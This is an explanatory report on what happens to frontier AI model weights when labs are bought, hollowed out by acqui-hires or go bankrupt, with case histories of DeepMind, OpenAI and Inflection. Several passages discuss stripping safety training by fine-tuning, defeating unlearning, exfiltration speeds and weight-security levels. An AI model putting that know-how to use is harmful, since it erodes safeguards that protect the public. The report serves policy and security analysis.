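# What happens to frontier AI model weights when companies are bought, hollowed out or go bankrupt

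## What model weights are and what it means to hold them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. When someone types a question, software turns the text into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, so different weights give different answers. A company that has trained a model keeps its weights as ordinary computer files. Most of the company's spending on research, chips and electricity goes into producing those files, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the security of AI systems, treats them as the end product of the whole investment.

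AI companies get bought, lose their staff to larger rivals and occasionally go bankrupt. Each time, someone ends up with the model weights, possibly someone no public body has reviewed. This was a matter for the companies' lawyers when models could do little harm, but it matters more for frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A US court took up a smaller case in the autumn of 2026, when the chatbot company Character.AI went into bankruptcy and its models and weights were listed among the assets for auction.

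### Files that run on rented chips

Weights do nothing on their own. A holder also needs separate software to run and manage the model, according to *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide by the law firm Cooley for companies that want to run models themselves. That software is easy to get. The Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (here, a parameter means one weight). Its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install the software and another to start the model.

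A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A 10-gigabit line, ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries ten billion bits a second at full speed. At eight bits to a byte, the model's eight trillion bits would take 800 seconds to transfer, a little over 13 minutes.

Moonshot AI's model is larger. Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight and about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). The same line would transfer the full version in an hour and a quarter and the compressed one in 19 minutes.

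Running the model is harder than moving it, and a home computer cannot do it. The previous model in the series, Kimi K3, is nearly the same size. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* calculates that its weights alone would fill 70-odd data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At half a byte per weight, they would fill about 18, not counting working memory. Few people own that many chips, but cloud companies rent them by the hour, so a holder with money and a willing supplier can run the model without owning a data centre.

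Copying a model's weight files produces an identical set and leaves the original in place, so a second copy can go unnoticed. The know-how behind a model is much harder to move. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US research institute RAND, describes training methods as scattered across source code, documents, messages and the expertise of staff, whereas the weights can be isolated as a single digital object. A company that wants the know-how therefore usually has to hire people, but it needs only the files to get the model as it stands.

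### Ownership, licence and custody

The owner of the weights has the legal right to decide what happens to them. The law protects weights mainly as trade secrets. A licence is the owner's permission to use them on stated terms. Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner can keep using the technology and license it to others. Custody means actual control over a copy.

Different parties often hold ownership, custody and the right to use a model's weights. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets custody of a copy and a licence with terms specific to that model, while Moonshot AI remains the owner. A cloud company that stores a laboratory's weights on its machines has at least physical custody, but normally no right to use them. A subscriber who chats with a model over the internet has no copy of the weights and no claim to one.

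What a person can do with a model depends on custody of its weights, while ownership and licences determine who can sue afterwards. Cooley lists terms that licences for downloadable models may carry, including limits on commercial use and a ban on using the model to train a competitor. Nothing in the files enforces these terms, so a holder who breaks them still has a working model. To enforce them, the owner must discover the breach, and a court must have jurisdiction over the holder.

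A seller's promise to delete its copies of the weights is hard to verify. The seller can let the buyer watch while it erases every copy on a list, but it cannot prove that the list is complete. Laboratories routinely make many copies, including snapshots saved during training, backups, compressed versions and versions adapted for one customer. *Security*, a talk on guarding data centres and weights on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to shrink. This is one person's impression, with no indication of how many laptops are involved.

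Searching for leftover copies does not prove that none remain either. The usual search compares digital fingerprints of files, and changing a single number changes the fingerprint, so the search misses a compressed or slightly retrained copy. A contract can set damages for a broken promise, which probably deters a solvent seller with a reputation to keep but has much less effect on a bankrupt company that has paid the last of its money to creditors.

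### How weights reach a new holder

The simplest way for control of the weights to change is for a buyer to purchase the whole company. Only the shares change hands, so the company still holds the weights and the files may never move, but a new parent now controls them.

In an asset purchase, the buyer acquires particular property rather than the company itself. When that property includes model weights, the buyer receives its own copy, and the seller still has its copies unless it keeps its promise to erase them.

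A licence-and-hire deal is a form of acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to take over a company's staff. The buyer also licenses the technology, and the original company continues to exist. If the licence covers delivery of the files, both companies hold the weights afterwards. Whether it does may well be unclear from a press release.

A lender can also end up with model weights. A company may pledge its property, including the weights, as security for a loan. The borrower holds the copies until it defaults. The lender, or whoever buys from the lender, then has a right to them and gets a usable copy once the borrower or its cloud host hands one over.

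Finally, in a court sale, the bankrupt company holds the weights until a judge approves a buyer. The buyer then receives a copy, and the estate (the property used to pay creditors) should keep only the money.

Transfers of weights differ in more than the number of copies. Someone who buys a whole company also gets its engineers, monitoring systems and contracts, while someone who buys assets or wins a court sale may get only the files. Lenders and a bankrupt company's creditors want their money back, so they have a strong incentive to accept the highest offer, whoever makes it.

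### What an unvetted owner could do

An unvetted owner is a holder of weights whose identity, intentions and security no public body has checked. Most would presumably be harmless and want to use the weights to run a business. The worry is about those who would do harm, and about well-meaning owners with poor security.

Such an owner could remove the model's safety training. After the main round of training, a laboratory trains a model further so that it refuses, for example, to help someone make a nerve agent. The weights encode those refusals. Other protections run on the laboratory's own servers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, lists classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls and continuing work to detect new ways around the safeguards. A buyer that received only the weights would have to build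 its own protections of this kind. Cooley likewise says that an organisation running a downloaded model becomes responsible for monitoring its use and guarding against inappropriate content.

Anyone who has the weights can easily overwrite the model's refusals by training it further, which engineers call fine-tuning. Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive this, with modest results so far. One method, "unlearning", tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art versions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is slightly more favorable, reporting that the best methods resist several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning,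 though even that is tiny compared with the original training.

The Singapore document's most encouraging result is that developers who filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data got a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as one with ordinary safeguards added afterwards. The filtering has to happen before training, so nobody can add this protection to a finished model that is about to be auctioned.

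All of this evidence comes from work on open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It also applies to a buyer of closed weights, who likewise has the files and can alter them in private. Selling closed weights may be even more dangerous than releasing open ones. A company that plans to publish a model can first test how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning, and can decide not to release it. A company that never meant to let the weights out may have relied on the outer layer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by international experts, says that stolen closed weights would pose much the same risks as open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

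An unvetted owner could also resell the weights to several customers, because it keeps its own copy after each sale. It could publish them, and after the first few thousand downloads no court order could recover every copy. *AI Security Priorities* describes an adversary who strips a model's safeguards and then redistributes it at scale. An owner that does none of this could still store the files carelessly. If a small company buys a model cheaply and keeps it on a rented server behind one password, much less scrupulous people could steal it.

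How much this matters depends on what the model can do. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) describes the tests behind the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts to break into a simulated company network with no planted way in, at a median cost of $168, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

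Because the safeguards were missing, the result overstates the danger from a member of the public, but not from a holder of the weights, who can run the model without safeguards at any time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, so the holder's advantage fades with time.

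### How well the present holders guard them

The usual scale for rating how well weights are protected comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report assesses how feasible each method of theft would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-equipped states. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods. The RAND report also sets out five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines roughly as follows.

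| Level | Whom a holder at this level can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professional attackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, and EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places them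 below it. Anonymous sources are weak evidence for the rating, but it is not surprising, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already described security across the industry as uneven, with some developers promising to withstand crime syndicates and insiders and others promising nothing in public. It also recorded that, as of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

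Anthropic thinks the most dangerous models will need more security than Level 3. Its policy recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. But Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the world may be less safe.

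Level 5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of its requirements, and the task force behind the draft hopes to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years and up to a billion dollars. Among other things, it requires a network with no outside connections and a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, so that the 13-minute transfer would be impossible even if other defences failed. Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on the host computer's processor to keep their memory isolated.

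All these levels rate defences against theft, but a buyer can get the weights without stealing them. The levels also rate the holder's buildings, machines and staff, which need not be included in a sale. Once delivered, weights that a laboratory kept at level 3 will be protected only at the level the buyer has reached. Thiergart and colleagues propose that a laboratory interview its employees and their referees before letting those employees near the most sensitive machines unescorted. That vetting does not extend to someone who buys the weights. The secure facilities in the draft take years to plan and build, so a buyer without one could not have it ready by delivery.

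## Promises made when AI laboratories were bought or funded, 2014 to 2023

Founders of AI laboratories have sometimes tried to set conditions in advance on what a buyer or investor may do with their models. Google agreed to such conditions when it bought the London laboratory DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014. OpenAI, which started in San Francisco as a nonprofit in 2015, published its own promises and then accepted billions of dollars from Microsoft.

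Many of these promises concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most of what people can do. At the time, nobody had built one and there was no agreed test for it.

### What Google agreed to when it bought DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google. He wanted its money and computers without giving up control. Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, in the Economist's magazine *1843*, reported that the companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought DeepMind. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind eventually developed, so that Google could not take it over unilaterally. All three founders reportedly sat on the board. Hodson relied on anonymous sources, and DeepMind declined to answer detailed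 questions about the agreement.

If the report is right, the founders got much more than an advisory committee. But the board had power only over AGI, which did not exist yet. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world champion at Go in 2016, was nowhere near AGI. As Hodson describes it, the board could have met for years with no model to control.

The other condition, according to Hassabis, banned any military or intelligence use of technology that came out of DeepMind. A former DeepMind researcher quotes him saying this in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*. The ban did not depend on anyone reaching AGI, so in principle it applied from the first day.

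DeepMind's founders evidently found the 2014 terms insufficient, because they spent years asking Google for more independence. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a May 2021 article in The Verge, summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on how the talks ended. The founders had suggested a nonprofit-like legal structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put in. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 alone.

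In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. A different ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would oversee its future work. The fate of the 2014 board is unclear. DeepMind said it still had operational autonomy and its parent company's full support. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

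The military condition did not hold either. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter asking Google to drop its military contracts, TIME reported. On 27 April 2026, Google signed an agreement allowing the US Defense Department to use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement covers Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google also agreed to adjust Gemini's safety settings at the government's request.

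This appears to conflict with the condition as Hassabis described it. Google might answer that Gemini comes from a merged laboratory and not from the company it bought in 2014, or that the condition had lapsed. Outsiders cannot judge either answer without the text of the sale agreement. Google may not have transferred the weights, since it told Bloomberg that the deal included API access, which lets a customer send requests to a model without receiving its files.

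### Who could have held Google to its word

Normally, only the parties who signed a contract are bound by it and can sue over it. Here Google bought the other party, DeepMind, and as its sole shareholder gained the usual power to replace the directors who would have to approve a lawsuit. The founders might have had a claim of their own if they signed personally, but they worked for Google and were still waiting for part of their money. Hodson put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million and reported that Google's parent, Alphabet, had apparently delayed the founders' payouts by two years. It is also hard to see what damages a court would award a founder for an army's use of a model.

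Members of the public were less able to enforce the promises. English law allows an outsider to enforce a contract term if the contract provides for it or if the term is meant to benefit that person. Neither company has pointed to any such right in the DeepMind agreements, and the public has never seen the terms, which makes them hard to enforce.

DeepMind's staff had some power over Google because they could leave. Hodson argued that Google would rather have them working for it at arm's length than see them go to Facebook or Apple. That threat may well have protected DeepMind for a while, but it did not stop the 2026 military agreement. More than 600 Google employees, out of a workforce well over 100,000, signed a letter against the agreement, according to Fortune (2026). A researcher who resigned writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract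 limits and oversight. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed.

Keeping such a promise can also lose a company customers. Anthropic refused a similar contract, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

By August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 terms, no longer ran the laboratory. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Staff quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described power shifting to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this. Several well-known engineers had just left for Anthropic, taking their know-how but not the weights, which stayed with Google.

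In 2016 DeepMind's health business began supplying British hospitals with Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that nobody would ever link patient data with Google accounts or services, and he set up an independent panel to review the work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was mostly for show. Its chair disagreed, because members could speak publicly about their findings. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health business, and DeepMind gave the hospitals three days' notice.

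The panel could criticise the move but had no power to stop it. DeepMind conceded, however, that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. The hospitals were independent of Google and responsible for their patients, and no one in a comparable position had a say over DeepMind's models.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and said it would work out the specifics case by case.

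The clause leaves most practical questions open, including who decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is. It also does not mention weights. "Assisting" could mean lending researchers or computing time, or handing over OpenAI's best model. A laboratory that stops competing might withdraw its products, stop training new models or just stop advertising. In each case its existing weights would remain, and someone would still have to guard them.

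Licensing models to an investor can also weaken a laboratory's promise. Microsoft never made the promise in OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI had stood aside for a rival, Microsoft could presumably have kept selling the OpenAI models it had already licensed, in competition with the project OpenAI was trying to help.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause about assisting a competitor as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But no rival had a contract entitling it to that assistance. State attorneys general can act when a charity misuses its assets, but a vague promise to help a competitor someday would give them little basis for doing so.

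In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise to step aside, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. OpenAI could drop that promise without any rival's permission, but it had to negotiate when it wanted to change Microsoft's licence that same month.

### November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board was entitled to do this because the nonprofit controlled the company. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat on the board.

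By Monday, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought both men back. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. The news site The Information reported that the board had meanwhile approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. He declined.

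The fight over who would run OpenAI was also a dispute about custody of its model weights. OpenAI owned the weights of GPT-4, then its best model, and the board controlled OpenAI. But Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained and served its models. The board could dismiss a chief executive, but it had no obvious way to get the weights back from Microsoft.

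Nadella made the point himself that week, telling the journalist Kara Swisher in an interview that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work, as well as the people, the computing power and the data. He had good reason to sound confident, since customers and shareholders were nervous and the contract was not public. Microsoft did not yet have the people, who had only threatened to join it.

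If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI would still have owned its models but would have had few people left to improve or even run them. Microsoft would have had the staff, the chips and a licence to the same technology without buying the company. Four months later, Microsoft made a roughly similar deal with another laboratory, Inflection.

If Anthropic had agreed to merge, OpenAI's board might have presented this as the kind of assistance its charter describes. The combined company would have owned OpenAI's weights, but there is no public evidence that the merger would have ended Microsoft's licence.

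OpenAI's board had one possible way to cut Microsoft off from later models, which was to declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights covered only technology short of AGI, and the board was supposed to decide when the company had reached it. The board did not claim that GPT-4 qualified, and it would have had a hard time persuading anyone that it did.

Altman returned within five days, with a largely new board. The licence probably made the staff's threat more believable, because at Microsoft they could have carried on with models they already knew. At a company without such rights, they would have had to start training again from nothing. The licence does not deserve all the credit, though, since a company that loses nine-tenths of its staff is in deep trouble whoever holds its weights.

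The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), spent 15 months investigating whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. According to *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the London law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA found that Microsoft had been an "influential actor, rather than driver of these events". It concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence", the lowest level of control in UK merger law, since 2019, but had never gained full control of OpenAI's policy. The CMA therefore had no jurisdiction. It had not investigated the 2019 arrangement at the time, and the deadline for doing so had passed. So it never ruled on whether the partnership harmed competition, let alone on whether Microsoft was a suitable holder of the weights.

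### Microsoft's rights from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI said it intended to license some of its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could use the model through OpenAI's service, but only Microsoft could use the underlying technology directly. By the time of the CMA's inquiry, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with some exceptions, although OpenAI could still sell products based on it.

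Microsoft and OpenAI published much more detail in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when an independent expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first.

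Under these terms, weights do not generally count as research. Microsoft said it "retains" rights to them, as well as to model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. The Decoder interpreted the terms the same way. The word "retains" also implies that Microsoft already had these rights, which gives Nadella's 2023 claim some support.

Models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use are an exception. They count as research, so Microsoft's rights to them apparently expire on the earlier date. This distinction could matter a great deal if OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to release.

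The partnership's new expert panel gave outsiders a decision that OpenAI's board had previously made alone, but its job was to settle a commercial question between two companies. It had no stated role in judging the safety guardrails, which the announcement did not define, or in deciding who should hold a dangerous model.

The panel lost much of its purpose six months later. Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue payments had both depended on when OpenAI reached AGI. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technical progress. Exclusivity had also conflicted with OpenAI's deal with Amazon, worth up to $50 billion, according to index.vn's *OpenAI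 ends Microsoft legal peril over its $50 billion Amazon deal*.

The size of Microsoft's shareholding in OpenAI is little guide to its rights over the models. Another investor could own the same share of a laboratory and have no right to run its models. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, down from 32.5% before recent funding rounds diluted it, yet its licence to the models was extended.

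But Microsoft's licence did not let it choose OpenAI's directors or stop OpenAI from negotiating with Apple, which the CMA cited as an example of OpenAI acting independently. A licence to future models is also worth little if the laboratory stops making them. A licence is most useful for models that already exist, which are the ones a buyer or a bankruptcy court would find in a sale.

The April 2026 terms also allow OpenAI to offer all its products through any cloud provider. Each provider that runs the models in its own data centres is another company with physical custody of the weights. Unless the unpublished contract provides otherwise, Microsoft could keep using the models until the end of 2032 even if OpenAI were sold.

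## The 2024 deals that hired the staff and licensed the models

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of Inflection, the laboratory he had started two years earlier. Microsoft also bought a licence to Inflection's technology but did not buy the company, which kept its models and its chatbot, Pi, and appointed a new chief executive the same day.

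By the end of August, three similar deals had followed. Amazon hired the founders of Adept, which built AI that operates other software, and of Covariant, which trained models for warehouse robots. Google hired the founders of Character.AI. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, describes licence-and-hire deals as an increasingly common way for large technology companies to get scarce AI staff, often without a formal merger review.

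After a deal like this, the company that owns the weights may have lost the people who knew how to look after them. The best public evidence comes from Microsoft's deal, because the UK's CMA investigated it and published a 56-page decision.

### What Microsoft and Inflection signed

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes Microsoft's job offers to almost all of Inflection's team and four accompanying agreements. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became its chief scientist. The third founder, Reid Hoffman, who already sat on Microsoft's board, did not move.

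The licence gave Microsoft non-exclusive rights to Inflection's intellectual property as of the date of the agreement. According to the CMA, it covered everything relevant to developing models and chatbots. It therefore included Inflection-2.5, which Inflection had released less than two weeks earlier, but apparently not any models Inflection might train later. Microsoft's licence from OpenAI, by contrast, includes future models.

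Microsoft also paid for a waiver in which Inflection and its shareholders promised not to sue over the hiring of Inflection's staff, and it made job offers only after it had that promise. It also increased Inflection's existing line of credit from Microsoft and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.

The last agreement addressed Inflection's lack of engineers, since hardly any remained. Microsoft agreed to assign some of the employees it had just hired from Inflection to give their former company engineering and technical support for a transition period.

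The price is usually given as $650 million, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) attributes to a person familiar with the deal. Fast Company's *Microsoft's Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* splits it into $620 million for the licence and $33 million for the waiver, and reports that both companies confirmed the licence fee. The $1 billion figure in its title comes from an anonymous insider and includes the pay packages for Suleyman and the others.

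The published decision confirms none of these sums. The CMA blacked out every price, how many people moved, how many stayed, the size of the credit increase and the length of the support period. It also blacked out its description of the licensed intellectual property and a further right that the licence granted, so the public cannot tell whether Microsoft was entitled to receive the weight files.

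Explanations of the licence also leave it unclear whether Microsoft received the weights. Fast Company describes the licence as a right to sell access to Inflection's model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft told the CMA that it was meant to let its new employees use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. Both may be true. Selling access to a model usually involves running it on the seller's own machines, which requires a copy of the weights, but avoiding lawsuits requires only permission.

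Outsiders also do not know how much of Microsoft's payment stayed with Inflection, or therefore what Inflection could afford to spend on running and guarding its models. Fast Company saw an internal document that put the expected cost of buying out shareholders at $380 million, which would leave about $273 million. But Maginative's *Microsoft Reportedly Paying Inflection $650 Million for AI Talent and Tech* reports that investors in a $1.3 billion funding round were to get back 1.1 times their money. That would be $1.43 billion, more than twice what Microsoft paid. Perhaps some investors kept their shares, or received part of the money later.

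### Where the weights could be afterwards

Inflection almost certainly kept a copy of its model weights. Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection still owned all its products and intellectual property. Inflection also continued to run Pi, and was evidently still operating the model in August 2024, when it announced a limit on free use to reduce the strain on its chips.

A second copy probably went to Azure. After the deal, Inflection announced that it would offer Inflection-2.5 to other companies, including on Azure. *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff* (Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes) describes the licence as making Inflection's models available for sale there. This doesn't establish that Microsoft's servers held the files, because Azure could have passed customers' requests to machines run by Inflection.

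Suleyman's new team may have had a copy of Inflection's models to work on, though this is more speculative. The licence seems broad enough to have let them use the models in their research. But Microsoft told the CMA that the team worked only on projects centred on Copilot, Microsoft's own chatbot, and that the company had no interest in a second one. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's models, which were at least as good, so it had little need to build on Inflection's.

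Some copies of Inflection's weights may have changed hands along with the computers. Inflection had worked with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave on what it called "one of the largest computing clusters in the world". The CMA found that Microsoft acquired computing clusters as part of the deal, but redacted the details. Its footnotes cite the same answer from Microsoft for both the cluster Inflection had commissioned and the capacity Microsoft acquired, so these were probably at least partly the same machines. If snapshots of the weights saved during training were still stored there, they would have come under Microsoft's control or stayed with the cloud host, unless someone erased them.

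Finally, Inflection could still license its models to others, and each customer that received the files would have added another copy.

Inflection was responsible for guarding its own copies of the weights, but it is unclear who there did this. The new chief executive, Sean White, started on the day of the announcement, and Inflection did not announce the rest of its new management team until 20 May, two months later. In the meantime, the people who best knew where the files were and who had access to them presumably worked for Microsoft. Those who came back to help under the transition agreement probably needed access to Inflection's systems. If so, Microsoft employees in practice helped guard, for some time, weights that Microsoft did not own.

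In July 2023, Inflection was one of seven companies that made voluntary public commitments on AI safety to the White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders for unreleased model weights. That commitment still applied to Inflection after March 2024 because the company still existed, but most of the staff who could have carried it out had left. Microsoft had made the same commitment, which may have offered some protection for any copies of the weights it received.

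There is no public report that anyone stole Inflection's weights, and a thief would gain little from them now. Inflection claimed in 2024 that its model came close to GPT-4, which put it near the frontier at the time, but anyone can now download much better models. The same arrangement would be more worrying with a model whose capabilities were still dangerous and scarce.

### Amazon's and Google's deals

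No regulator has published a comparable account of the other three deals, so less is known about their terms. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* reports that Adept, valued at more than $1 billion, lost its founders and about 66% of its employees to Amazon. Covariant and Character.AI also lost their founders but kept most of their staff. Google reportedly paid Character.AI $2.7 billion, about four times what Microsoft paid Inflection.

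| Deal | What the buyer licensed | Who left | What stayed behind | What became of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Existing intellectual property, non-exclusively | Two of three founders and almost all staff | Ownership of the models, Pi, a larger credit line | Turned to business customers; its new chief executive said in late 2024 that it no longer competed to build next-generation models. Its condition in 2026 is unclear |
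| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Agent technology, a family of models and some datasets | Founders and about 66% of staff | The company and about a third of staff | Continued with a new chief executive and a narrower focus on agent software. Its condition in 2026 is unclear |
| Amazon and Covariant, August 2024 | Robotics models, non-exclusively | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | The company, its customers and most staff | Continued to serve its customers under a new chief executive. Its condition in 2026 is unclear |
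| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Language-model technology as it then stood, non-exclusively | Both founders and about 30 of roughly 130 staff | The chatbot service, its users, the models and about 100 staff | Went into bankruptcy in autumn 2026 |

The buyers did not say when they announced the deals whether they would receive weight files. Amazon seems likely to have received them, because it said it was licensing models from both companies. Google's licence was described as being for "technology", which could mean weights, code, training methods or just permission to use ideas the founders already had.

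Headcount is a poor measure of what these companies lost. Character.AI kept more than three-quarters of its staff, but those who left included many of the people who trained its models. It could still run its service, and it moved towards using models made by others. A company in that position has less reason to spend money protecting its old weights.

These deals can also leave the owner of the weights financially weaker. Much of Google's money went to Character.AI's investors, and a large part of Microsoft's payment apparently went to Inflection's, so the investors had less at stake in whether their companies survived. The 2024 deal may not have caused Character.AI's bankruptcy two years later, since a company with a popular product but no prospect of training competitive models might have failed anyway. But the deal left the models with a company that later had to sell them, and Google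 may still have a copy of the 2024 versions.

### Microsoft's argument that hiring is not a merger

The CMA can review a deal only if two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. UK law defines an enterprise as all or part of the activities of a business. It need not be a company, but it must be more than what the courts call bare assets, such as equipment that anyone could buy separately.

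Microsoft argued that it had acquired only bare assets. Inflection's employees had resigned one by one and accepted individual offers, none of which depended on how many colleagues also accepted. Some stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said that recruiting from another company is a normal part of a free labour market and "self-evidently not the acquisition of an enterprise".

It also pointed out that Inflection still owned its models and could license them to anyone, so it controlled their commercial future. Nobody at Microsoft was continuing Inflection's business of building a consumer chatbot and using it to win paying business customers. Pi's users and their data had not moved to Microsoft.

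This is a serious argument, because if hiring many people from one company counted as a merger, a regulator might have to approve ordinary recruitment, and employees might find it harder to leave a failing company together. Microsoft gave the CMA several examples of AI teams that had moved between companies or founded new ones that became strong competitors.

The CMA answered that the substance of a deal matters more than its legal form. It relied on a 2015 Supreme Court judgment about Eurotunnel, which had bought ferries from SeaFrance, a French operator in liquidation. Under that judgment, the question is whether the buyer got more than it could have by buying equipment and hiring people separately, and whether the extra benefit came from those assets having been used together before.

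The CMA thought an AI laboratory's main asset was its team. Models become obsolete quickly, so old intellectual property soon loses its value unless people with the right expertise keep developing it. Microsoft had obtained a group that already shared projects, priorities and ways of working and could start on Copilot immediately. The CMA concluded that the group was continuing at least Inflection's consumer AI work inside Microsoft, even if the product had a different name.

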